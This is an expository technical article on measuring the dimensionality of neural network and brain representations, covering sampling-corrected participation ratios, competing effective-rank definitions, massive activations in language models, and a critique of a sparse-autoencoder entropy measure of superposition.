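With 200 inputs, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the naive estimate is about 28.6. The next table gives the estimate for other sample sizes with the same true value.

| Inputs | Recorded neurons | Naive estimate when the true value is 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 28.6 |
| unlimited | 100 | 33.3 |
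| 200 | unlimited | 40 |
| 900 | 900 | 45 |

Showing more images cannot make up for missing neurons, and getting within 10 per cent of the truth takes 900 of each.

The law follows from comparing inputs with one another. Let kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j, divided by the number of neurons. For centred data, the matrix of these numbers has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C, up to a constant factor, so the trace formula works for it as well. Suppose that all inputs evoke equally strong responses, scaled so that every kᵢᵢ is 1. The squared trace is then P². The sum of squared entries consists of P ones on the diagonal and P(P − 1) values of kᵢⱼ² off it. Dividing by P² gives

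1/PR_naive = 1/P + (1 − 1/P) × (average of kᵢⱼ² over pairs of different inputs)

With unlimited inputs and neurons, only the average of kᵢⱼ² remains, so its true value must be 1/γ. With only Q neurons, chance similarities between activation vectors add about 1/Q to this average. When P, Q and γ are large, the products of these small terms are negligible, and the law follows.

The derivation assumes that inputs evoke equally strong responses and that neurons respond equally strongly overall. If half of the inputs evoke no response, 200 inputs count as only 100 in the law. Solving the law for γ is therefore not a reliable correction when response strengths vary a lot.

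### Leaving out the coincidences

The term 1/P comes from comparing each input with itself, and 1/Q comes similarly from comparing each neuron with itself. As a remedy, Chun and colleagues propose leaving those comparisons out.

A simpler problem shows why this works. Suppose a number is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and someone wants to estimate the square of its mean, which is 4, from two independent draws. Squaring the average of the draws gives 1, 4, 4 or 9 for the four equally likely pairs. These average 4.5, which is too high because the square of the average includes each draw multiplied by itself. Multiplying the first draw by the second instead gives 1, 3, 3 or 9, which average 4.

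The participation ratio involves products of four activations. Write a(i, m) for the activation of neuron m on input i. Leaving centring aside, the denominator is the average of

a(i, m) × a(j, m) × a(i, n) × a(j, n)

over all choices of two inputs i and j and two neurons m and n. The naive estimate includes the cases in which i = j or m = n. The corrected one averages only over different inputs and different neurons, and it treats the numerator, the average of a(i, m)² × a(j, n)², in the same way. Centring introduces products that involve up to four inputs, which must all be different, so the method needs at least four inputs. A computer can obtain these restricted sums by taking the full sums and subtracting the coincidences, and for large matrices the cost grows at the same rate as that of the naive estimate.

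The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, whatever the distribution of response strengths. Their ratio still has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The corrected value estimates the participation ratio of the larger population, so it can exceed the number of recorded neurons. One can also correct for the sampling of inputs alone or of neurons alone.

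Recordings are also noisy, so Chun and colleagues use a second recording of the same neurons and stimuli. Each product combines activations from both recordings, which averages out noise that is independent between them but not slow drift that affects both.

### Tests on simulated data, brains and a language model

Chun and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50. They gave every input and every neuron a random vector of 50 numbers, and set each neuron's activation for each input to the inner product of their vectors plus a little noise. They varied the number of inputs while holding the number of neurons at 100, and varied the number of neurons while holding the number of inputs at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight bias only for very small samples. The naive estimate and the two partial corrections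 had much larger errors.

They then used four sets of brain responses to natural images: calcium imaging of mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and functional MRI of human visual cortex. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these responses, so they took random subsets of the images and neurons and checked whether the estimates changed. The fully corrected estimate hardly changed. The estimate corrected only for the sampling of images still depended on the number of neurons, and the one corrected only for the sampling of neurons still depended on the number of images. The naive estimate depended on both.

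An estimate can be stable and still wrong, so the simulated data are better evidence of whether it is right. The method also assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample of the population, but electrodes tend to pick up neurons from the same few layers or depths of the cortex. Chun and colleagues can reweight the data to compensate, but only if the experimenter knows how the sample differs from the population.

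The last test used Llama 3, a language model from Meta whose layers represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The inputs were 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese and Kazakh. Chun and colleagues took the vector for the last token of each sentence, estimated the dimensionality separately for each language and averaged the results. When they used only some of the sentences, correcting only for the sampling of inputs worked as well as the full correction. Correcting only for the sampling of neurons was no better than the naive estimate.

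In an artificial network, the researcher observes every neuron in the layer, so there is no larger population to infer. The neuron term in the law is also much smaller than the input term. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the input term 1/P is 0.021, while the neuron term 1/4,096 is 0.0002. Correcting for inputs alone is therefore the natural choice for a fully observed layer.

The input term can still hide real differences between layers. With 48 sentences, the law predicts naive estimates of about 24 for a layer with a true value of 50 and about 32 for one with a true value of 100, so the second layer appears only about a third higher when it is actually twice as high. In Llama 3, the naive estimate from a tenth of the sentences was far too low but had roughly the right profile, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between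 layers that the naive one had flattened. Researchers who can run a model on a million varied inputs hardly need the correction, but it matters when they study a narrow category with only a few dozen examples.

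## Effective rank: two definitions under one name

The participation ratio is an order-2 count, while the effective rank is an order-1 count. Some papers compute the effective rank from singular values and others from covariance eigenvalues, and the results can be very different. In one layer of a small language model, the effective rank is 1.06 when computed from the eigenvalues and 120 when computed from the singular values.

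### Roy and Vetterli's definition

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of rank that an optimiser could lower. In several signal-processing problems, the right parameter values are those that make a matrix lose rank. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The usual workaround is to minimise a chosen singular value, but this requires knowing the target rank in advance and is very sensitive to noise.

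For a matrix A with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, they defined

pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

erank(A) = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

In the earlier example of four inputs and two neurons, the centred activation matrix has singular values 4 and 2. The shares are 2/3 and 1/3, the entropy is 0.637, and the effective rank is 1.89.

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank always lies between 1 and the rank, and it stays the same when all activations are multiplied by a constant or the activation vectors are rotated. Rescaling a single neuron does change it. For example, two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance have an effective rank of 2, and doubling the activations of one lowers it to 1.89, while the rank stays at 2.

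Roy and Vetterli also proved that erank(A + B) is at most erank(A) + erank(B) when A and B are positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues), as covariance matrices are. If a layer's activity is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, the activity's covariance matrix is the sum of the parts' covariance matrices, so its effective rank is at most the sum of theirs.

The proof first pools the eigenvalues of A and B into one list, as if the two parts occupied separate spaces. The effective number of this list is at most the sum of the effective numbers for A and B. The proof then compares the list with the eigenvalues of A + B, which are at least as uneven because any overlap between the parts concentrates the variance. For instance, if each part has variance 1 along the same direction, the pooled list is (1, 1) and its effective number is 2. The sum A + B has a single nonzero eigenvalue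 of 2, so its effective rank is 1. Roy and Vetterli left open whether the inequality holds for arbitrary matrices, including activation matrices.

### Campbell's interpretation

The entropy formula can also be interpreted as measuring how many coordinates of a random vector are significant on average. Roy and Vetterli took this interpretation from a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell on what he called the coefficient rate.

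Suppose a random vector has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 2, which are 2/3 and 1/3 of the total. If we draw R independent copies of the vector and multiply together one coordinate from each copy, there are 2^R possible products. The variance of each product is the product of its factors' variances, so a product with j factors from the higher-variance coordinate has (2/3)^j × (1/3)^(R − j) of the total variance.

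Suppose we want to keep as few products as possible while losing almost none of the total variance. Choosing a product at random, with the shares as probabilities, is like making R tosses of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, where j is the number of heads. When R is large, j is almost certain to be close to 2R/3, so products with j in that range hold nearly all the variance. Products with a much larger j have more variance each, but there are too few of them to add much to the total.

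For R = 30, there are about 30 million products with j = 20, out of 1.07 billion. The 30th root of 30 million is 1.78, compared with 2 for the full set. The corresponding root rises to 1.87 for R = 300 and 1.887 for R = 3,000, and it approaches 1.89, the exponential of the entropy. Each copy therefore contributes about 1.89 significant coordinates out of 2. Campbell proved more generally that if K is the number of products needed, K^(1/R) tends to the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares as R grows.

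To apply this argument to a matrix A, Roy and Vetterli imagine random vectors whose variances equal the singular values of A. But the singular values of a centred activation matrix are proportional to the standard deviations of the activations along their principal directions, and the squares of the singular values are proportional to the variances. Campbell's interpretation therefore describes the activations themselves only if we apply the formula to their covariance matrix. In the two-neuron example, the variances along the principal directions are 4 and 1, so an activation vector has 1.65 significant coordinates, not the 1.89 we get from the singular values.

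### One formula, two matrices

The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so applying Roy and Vetterli's formula to the covariance matrix gives the eigenvalue effective rank, while applying it to the activation matrix gives the singular-value effective rank. Both uses can fairly cite their paper, which illustrates the idea with the covariance matrix of two highly correlated variables. The two statistics still differ for the same activations, because the eigenvalue version uses the squared singular values of the activation matrix, and squaring gives the largest ones a bigger share of the total.

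The singular-value version became popular in machine learning as RankMe. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for choosing between image models trained without labels. The researchers computed it from the matrix of embeddings, the vectors a network outputs during this kind of training, and found that 25,600 images were enough for an accurate estimate. Their formula also adds a tiny constant to every share, which hardly changes the result. They recommended comparing only runs of the same training method, because factors other than rank also affect performance.

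The name does not reliably identify the formula. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also uses the name RankMe, but computes the entropy from covariance eigenvalues. It writes them as σᵢ, the usual symbol for singular values, so the difference is easy to miss. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) also applies the formula to covariance eigenvalues, but calls the result effective rank and credits Roy and Vetterli.

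### One spectrum, four numbers

The two definitions give different values for a layer whose 1,000 covariance eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. The eigenvalues sum to 7.485 and their squares sum to 1.644, so the participation ratio is 7.485²/1.644 ≈ 34. The entropy of the eigenvalue shares is 5.191, so the eigenvalue effective rank is e^5.191, or about 180. The singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, which sum to 61.8. The entropy of their shares is 6.668, so the singular-value effective rank is e^6.668, or about 787.

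The last entry in the table is the order-2 count of the singular values, 61.8²/7.485 ≈ 510, which lets us separate the effect of the order from the effect of squaring the singular values.

| List that supplies the shares | Order 1 | Order 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular values, 1/√i | 787 | 510 |
| Covariance eigenvalues, 1/i | 180 | 34 |

Moving from singular values to eigenvalues divides the count by 4.4 at order 1 and by 15 at order 2. Raising the order from 1 to 2 divides it by 1.5 for singular values and by 5.3 for eigenvalues. Both changes give the large values more weight, and each reduces the count more when the other is also made.

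Directions 501 to 1,000, the smaller half of the spectrum, make up 30% of the sum of the singular values, 9% of the sum of the eigenvalues and 0.06% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The singular-value effective rank therefore depends heavily on hundreds of weak directions that barely affect the participation ratio.

The singular-value effective rank also depends more on how far the spectrum extends. If the same spectrum continued to 1/10,000, the participation ratio would rise from 34 to 58 and the eigenvalue effective rank from 180 to about 740. The singular-value effective rank would rise from 787 to about 7,570, almost in proportion to the number of directions. The added eigenvalues together would hold less than a quarter of the variance.

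### The same layer with 1.06 or 120 dimensions

Real activations can produce an even larger gap. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) computed both effective ranks for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers and a width of 1,024. The numbers below are for the original pretrained model, which Wang compared with checkpoints damaged by further training. The activation matrix had about 31,000 rows, one for each token in 256 text sequences. Wang repeated the calculation after rescaling every token's vector to the same length.

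| Activations | Variance along the largest direction | Eigenvalue effective rank | Singular-value effective rank, uncentred | Singular-value effective rank, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 14, raw | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
| Layer 14, rescaled | 5.8% | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last layer, raw | 13.4% | 193 | 771 | 823 |
| Last layer, rescaled | 13.1% | 192 | 765 | 818 |

The participation ratio of the raw states at layer 14 is about 1.01, which follows from the largest direction's share of the variance. The squared shares sum to at least 0.995² = 0.99003, and the remaining half per cent of the variance can add at most 0.005² = 0.00003 to that sum.

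The eigenvalue effective rank can vary almost as little. It would be 1.03 if the remaining half per cent all lay along one other direction, and 1.07 if it were spread evenly over the other 1,023, so the measured value of 1.06 gives very little information about how the rest of the activity is arranged. The centred singular-value effective rank would be 1.3 in the first case and 227 in the second, because taking square roots greatly increases the combined share of many small eigenvalues. As Wang points out, it still responds to changes in the rest of the spectrum, while the eigenvalue version is already at its floor in this healthy model.

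### Massive activations

A direction can hold 99.5% of the variance because of a few tokens with extremely long vectors. Such vectors can come from massive activations, which are huge values in a few neurons at a few token positions, most often at the start of the text. Early layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention although they carry little information. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten language models and found that the largest principal direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

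Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one very long vector is enough to produce a dominant direction. The largest squared singular value of a matrix is the largest total squared projection of its rows onto any single direction. In the direction of the longest row, this total is at least that row's squared length, and it is larger if other rows partly align with it. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, one vector has length 100 and the others have length 1. The long vector's squared length is 10,000, compared with 999 for the rest combined, so one direction holds at least 90.9% of the total squared length.

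The long vectors also point in nearly the same direction from one text to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found this in Qwen3-4B, even though that model has no special token to mark the start of a text. The long vectors from thousands of texts therefore add up along one direction instead of spreading across many.

Delisle and Tan measured the middle layer and found that leaving out the first token of each text removes the problem in some models but not in others.

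| Model | Variance along the largest direction, all tokens | Without the first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, these shares imply a participation ratio of 1.07 with all tokens and at least 35 without the first token, since the ratio is never less than one over the largest share. The Llama result also depends on whether the text begins with the usual start token. When Delisle and Tan did not add it, excluding the first position lowered the share only from 98.2% to 91.3%.

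Removing tokens by vector length can work where removing them by position fails. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed all tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. These were only 0.8% of the tokens, but removing them reduced the largest direction's share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

### Centring and rescaling

Subtracting the mean removes a dominant direction when all tokens share the same offset, but not when a few tokens with large values produce it. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens have the value L along some direction and the rest have 0. The mean square along that direction is fL², the mean is fL, and the variance is fL² − f²L² = f(1 − f)L². Centring therefore removes only a fraction f of the mean square, which is 1% if one token in a hundred has the value L. This fits the raw states at layer 14, where centring changed the singular-value effective rank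 only from 120 to 121.

Centring matters more when the mean of the data is far from zero. In the two-neuron example, centring changes the singular values from 9.38 and 2 to 4 and 2, which raises the singular-value effective rank from 1.59 to 1.89. The version based on squared singular values rises from 1.20 to 1.65. In the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, centring raised the singular-value effective rank from 771 to 823.

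Rescaling every token's vector to the same length stops massive activations from dominating the total squared length, because each token then contributes equally. At layer 14, rescaling raised the eigenvalue effective rank from 1.06 to 309. It had little effect at the last layer, where Wang took the activations after the model's final normalisation step. Rescaling also discards real differences in length between ordinary tokens, so the result describes the spread of their directions and not of the original vectors.

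In the rescaled states, which layer fills more dimensions depends on the definition. The eigenvalue effective rank is 309 at layer 14 and 192 in the last layer, while the centred singular-value effective rank is 782 at layer 14 and 818 in the last layer. Both versions use centred data, so the reversal must come from squaring the singular values. The largest direction holds 13.1% of the variance in the last layer and 5.8% at layer 14, and this concentration lowers the eigenvalue version much more than the singular-value version.

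### Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream using the singular-value effective rank of centred activations. They collected 10 million vectors of each type and excluded those with extreme lengths.

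The effective rank was about 60% of the width for the attention outputs and about 90% for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096, these are roughly 2,500 and 3,700 dimensions. The difference appeared across layers, datasets and several model families.

Excluding extreme vectors greatly affects the figure for the residual stream. When Delisle and Tan measured the same model with all tokens included, one direction held 96.6% of the variance. If that were the case here, the singular-value effective rank could not exceed 69% of the width, even if the rest of the variance were spread evenly. The attention outputs might then have looked no more compressed than the residual stream.

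A test of the model's behaviour supports the finding without using an entropy formula. Wang and colleagues deleted the activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored them one principal direction at a time, starting with the largest. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the directions for the attention outputs, 95.3% for the feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

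The compression comes largely from the output projection, the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads. It shrinks some directions much more than others, and the spaces that different heads write to overlap. The finding matters for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries had more latents that never activate when the effective rank was low. Starting the dictionary directions inside the space that the activations fill greatly reduced the number of unused latents, although the researchers did not establish exactly how low rank leads to them.

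### Compression in the middle layers

Several studies have found that language models' activations fill few dimensions in the middle layers and more towards the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the squared singular values. Their measure is related to the eigenvalue effective rank, but they did not centre the activations. They tested six models on 7,500 grade-school maths problems and found that the entropy dropped in the same layers where the first token's vector became extremely long. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and vector length had an average correlation of −0.9.

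They then tested whether the long vector was the cause. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, which stopped its vector from growing. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 through the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. In models that build up the massive activation in several stages, they had to block every stage to eliminate the compression.

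Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a similar profile with a different calculation. For each prompt separately, Eliasof subtracted the mean token vector and computed the eigenvalue effective rank of the covariances between token positions. Eliasof tested 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, sampling five depths from the first layer to the last. In every model, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose. Eliasof interprets this as the model first compressing the whole prompt and then building up the structure it needs to compare the answers.

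A single massive token would produce the same minimum, since subtracting the mean does not remove it. The dip alone is therefore weak evidence that the model compresses the representation of the other tokens. Wang's figures for Qwen3-0.6B suggest that much of the effect comes from vector length. On the raw states, the eigenvalue effective rank is far lower at layer 14 than in the last layer, but after rescaling it is higher at layer 14. That comparison covers only two layers of one small model, and the singular-value version still dips slightly at layer 14. Other evidence supports Eliasof's interpretation better, such as the finding that the later expansion follows the division of the prompt into context and answer options.

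### What a paper needs to state

A paper that cites Roy and Vetterli for effective rank still needs to state whether it computed the shares from singular values or covariance eigenvalues. It also needs to state whether it centred the data and, if so, whether it took the mean over a whole dataset, over the tokens of one prompt or across neurons. For language models, the treatment of extreme tokens can affect the result more than any other choice, so the paper should report any rescaling, exclusion by vector length or removal of the first token.

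The count cannot exceed the number of rows or the width. Eliasof's count for a centred prompt of 50 tokens is therefore at most 49, whatever the model's width, while Wang's count over 31,000 tokens can reach the full 1,024 dimensions. The point in the network where activations are measured can also change the count, because activations before and after a normalisation step can have very different spectra.

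Papers that report the entropy itself should also give its units. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe theirs both as being in bits and as normalised. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 1.41, but a normalised entropy of 0.5 (half the maximum) in a 4,096-dimensional space corresponds to an effective rank of 64.

Reporting the largest eigenvalue's share of the total is also useful, because it shows when one direction dominates. Publishing the whole spectrum is better, because readers can then compute the participation ratio and, for centred data, both effective ranks.

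## The entropy of sparse-dictionary activation mass

The participation ratio and the effective ranks cannot exceed the layer's width, but the dictionary entropy count, F, can be as high as the number of latents in the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues designed F to measure superposition in networks whose true features are unknown.

### The calculation

For a layer of width N, the procedure has six steps.

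1. Run the network on many inputs and record the layer's activation vectors.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with D latents on these vectors, or load an existing one.
3. Add up each latent's absolute activation over all the inputs.
4. Divide each sum by the total for all latents, which gives the activation masses p₁, …, p_D.
5. Compute F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the order-1 effective number of the masses.
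6. Divide F by N to get ψ, the number of effective features per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1. In most of their experiments the dictionary has four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and the penalty λ is 0.1.

Here is an example with four inputs and four latents.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
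| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mass | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The entropy of these masses is 1.75 bits, so F is 3.36. If the layer has two neurons, ψ is 1.68.

A latent's mass is proportional to how often it fires times its average strength when it fires. Latent 3 fires once at strength 1 and latent 4 fires twice at strength 0.5, so they have the same mass. Latent 1 has the most mass because it is always on, but a latent that never changes carries no information about the input.

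The calculation does not use the latents' directions. In the pentagon example, each of the five latents has a fifth of the mass, so F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. F would also be 5 if the five latents had orthogonal directions, or if they all had the same direction but fired on different inputs.

### Is activation a budget?

Bereska and colleagues cite the sparsity penalty to justify using absolute activation. The penalty adds λ to the training loss for each unit of activation, so they treat total activation as a limited resource and a latent's mass as its share. They also state that a latent's activation measures its marginal contribution to the reconstruction.

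We can check this for a single active latent with unit direction d and activation z. The loss on an activation vector x is

‖x − zd‖² + λz = ‖x‖² − 2z(d·x) + z² + λz

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives −2(d·x) + 2z + λ = 0, so

z = d·x − λ/2

If d·x is below λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. When several latents are active, the same formula holds for each, with x replaced by x minus the other latents' contributions to the reconstruction.

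Equation 10 in the paper, the corresponding condition, divides the projection by λ instead of subtracting λ/2. If x has length 1 and lies exactly along d, and λ is 0.1, the derivation gives z = 0.95 and a loss of 0.0975, while the paper's formula gives z = 10 and a loss of 82. As λ approaches zero, the activation given by the paper's formula grows without limit, although the correct value approaches 1.

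The claim about marginal contributions is also wrong. At the optimum, one more unit of activation would reduce the squared error at the same rate, λ, for every active latent, regardless of its current activation. A latent's total contribution depends on the square of its activation z, because removing the latent while holding the others fixed raises the loss by z². A latent with activation 2 therefore reduces the loss four times as much as one with activation 1, but F gives it only twice the mass. Bereska and colleagues reject squared activations because squares give outliers too much weight. That preference is reasonable, but it does not follow from the training objective.

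A weaker version of the budget argument holds, in that a latent's mass is exactly its share of the total sparsity penalty over the dataset. But the penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each unit of activation without fixing the total activation, which can therefore differ from one input to the next.

### Shrinkage

The λ/2 in the formula makes every active latent weaker than its projection. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this bias shrinkage and credits Wright and Sharkey with describing it. An ordinary encoder can easily produce shrinkage. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) points out that a ReLU with a bias acts as a shrink function for positive values, because it subtracts a constant and replaces any negative result with zero.

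*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured shrinkage by holding the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed, then adjusting the latents' activations to improve the reconstruction. The activations tended to rise in autoencoders trained with the penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest activations on each input and need no penalty. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test, the adjustment raised activations in the penalised autoencoder by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap.

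Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from each activation, so weak latents lose a larger proportion. If it reduced all activations by the same percentage, F would not change. Suppose two latents fire equally often, with projections of 1 and 0.2. Without shrinkage, F would be 1.57. When λ is 0.2, shrinkage subtracts 0.1 from each, which leaves 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers F to 1.38.

Shrinkage also makes F depend on the scale of the activations, which does not affect the participation ratio or the effective rank. If we multiply all activations in this example by 10 and keep λ at 0.2, the two latents have strengths of 9.9 and 1.9, and F is 1.55. Two layers that differ only in scale can therefore have different values of F when their autoencoders use the same penalty.

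### What the source coding theorem guarantees

Bereska and colleagues also interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem as the reason. The theorem applies to a source that emits symbols drawn independently from a known distribution. It shows that a code must use, on average, at least as many bits per symbol as the entropy for a receiver to recover the sequence, and that codes for long sequences can get arbitrarily close to this limit.

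If the masses in the example are the probabilities of four symbols, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach the limit exactly, with an average length of 1.75 bits. A source with 3.36 equally likely symbols would have the same entropy, so 3.36 is the effective size of the alphabet. An appendix to the paper correctly describes entropy as a minimum expected code length, but the theorem does not support the step from code length to neurons.

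To apply the theorem to activation masses, we would have to pick units of activation at random, one after another, and transmit which latent each belongs to. But each activation vector in a layer carries several latents at once, along with their strengths. Whether those latents interfere depends on which ones are active together, and the masses contain no information about that.

Two latents with half of the mass each always give F = 2, but the number of dimensions they need varies.

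| How the two latents fire | Dimensions needed |
| --- | --- |
| Always together, at equal strength | 1, because one direction carries their common strength |
| Independently, at any strength | 2, to recover both strengths on every input |
| Never together | 1, with opposite directions and a ReLU read-out |

F can also be far too low. If any combination of latents can occur and the latents must not interfere with each other, each one needs its own orthogonal direction, however rarely it fires. Bereska and colleagues imagine a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but has an F of only 50 because most of them rarely activate. Giving each feature an orthogonal direction would still take 1,000 neurons. With 50 neurons, interference might be rare, but the encoding would not be lossless. The order-0 count, which includes every latent with non-zero mass, gives the number of orthogonal directions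 needed.

In the pentagon, by contrast, F overestimates the number of neurons needed. F is 5, but two neurons are enough because only one feature is active at a time.

In their discussion of limitations, Bereska and colleagues interpret F more cautiously, as the effective size of the alphabet in the network's internal communication rather than a literal count of features. They recommend using it to compare networks analysed with the same autoencoder settings. This interpretation doesn't depend on the equation or the theorem, but it requires evidence that F rises and falls with something of interest and that faults in the autoencoder don't cause the differences in F between networks.

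### Toy models with known features

Bereska and colleagues tested F on 100 toy models that each passed 20 features through 5 neurons. The models differed in sparsity, the probability that a feature was absent, which ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. Higher sparsity led the models to store more features, so ψ should range from about 1 to 4.

They first computed reference values from the models' weights, where the overlaps between feature directions are visible. The entropy measure, when applied to the weights, had a correlation of 0.99 with these overlap patterns. A simpler baseline, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, correlated equally well.

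They then treated the features as unknown. They collected 10,000 activation vectors from each model, trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents and computed F from its activations. The correlation between F and the reference values was 0.94. The baseline failed when they applied it to the autoencoder's weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7. The entropy measure stayed reliable over a wide range of settings, but the correlation fell when the penalty was extreme or the dictionary was far too small or too large.

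This is good evidence that F can track the amount of superposition through an autoencoder, but weaker evidence that the count itself is accurate, since a measure that was always double the true count would have the same correlation. The setting was also favourable, because all 20 features within each model were equally frequent and had the same range of strengths, so every well-stored feature should have had a similar mass. In a language model, some features are thousands of times rarer than others, and F depends on both the number of features and how unevenly the network uses them.

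### Dictionary size

If F measures something about the network, it should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal indicating which group mattered. The network had to decide whether that group contained an odd number of ones. They trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents at several penalties.

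F levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was 0.1 or more, but kept growing over the whole range when λ was 0.01. At λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth under the weak penalty to feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what the network represents as one feature.

A weak penalty does little to discourage wasteful combinations. In the pentagon, rebuilding the vector for feature 1 from its two neighbours instead of its own latent increases the penalty by only 0.022 at λ = 0.01, and by 0.22 at λ = 0.1.

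Even a strong penalty does not remove the incentive to split a feature into specialised versions that fire on different inputs. Suppose a feature's activation vector has length 1 but comes in two variants, 20° apart. A single latent halfway between them misses 3% of the squared length. Two latents, one for each variant, miss nothing apart from shrinkage. With the best activations, the second latent lowers the average loss by 0.030 at λ = 0.01, by 0.029 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.015 at λ = 1. It also raises F from 1 to 2. *Interpretability as Compression* argues more generally that optimising only reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries, and proposes instead judging a dictionary by the total length of the description it gives. The training objective therefore does not guarantee a plateau like the one in the 64-neuron network, though that plateau is an encouraging result for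 that network.

A formula shows how much such changes matter. Suppose a group of latents holds a fraction p of the total mass and has an effective number A on its own, while the other latents have an effective number B. Writing each mass as its group's fraction times its share within the group, and adding up the entropy, gives

F = (A/p)^p × (B/(1 − p))^(1 − p)

Splitting every latent in the first group into m equally active parts multiplies A by m and therefore F by m^p. For a given m, F grows most when the split latents hold the most mass.

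Duplicates have the same effect, and their number depends on the type of autoencoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several types on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with about 32 active latents per token. The smallest dictionaries had about 247 duplicated latents (roughly 8%) when trained with a ReLU and a penalty, but only about 15 with TopK. If pairs of identical, equally active latents held 16% of the mass, merging each pair would lower F by about 10%.

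### Pythia-70M

The largest network that Bereska and colleagues measured was Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and a width of 512. They reused autoencoders with 32,768 latents each from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and computed F for the attention outputs, the feed-forward (MLP) outputs and the residual stream.

The highest count came from an early MLP labelled MLP 1. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 5, so this may be the second MLP rather than the first. The paper gives two values for the count. In the text, 21,000 latents are active and F is 5,600, which makes ψ about 11. A figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, about 20 times the layer's width, and the text repeats the factor of 20. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

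Both values are far above 512, but the comparisons between layers matter more for the cautious reading of F. Bereska and colleagues found the highest counts in the MLPs, followed by the residual stream and then attention. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again towards the end and then declined. They note that studies of the intrinsic dimension of activations have also found a peak in the early-to-middle layers.

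The quality of the autoencoders varies similarly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports the following figures for the MLPs, where a latent counts as alive if it fires at least once on an evaluation batch.

| MLP | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Latents alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97% | 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 85% | 69 | 44% |
| 2 | 99% | 88 | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 160 | 25% |
| 4 | 92% | 100 | 29% |
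| 5 | 96% | 102 | 35% |

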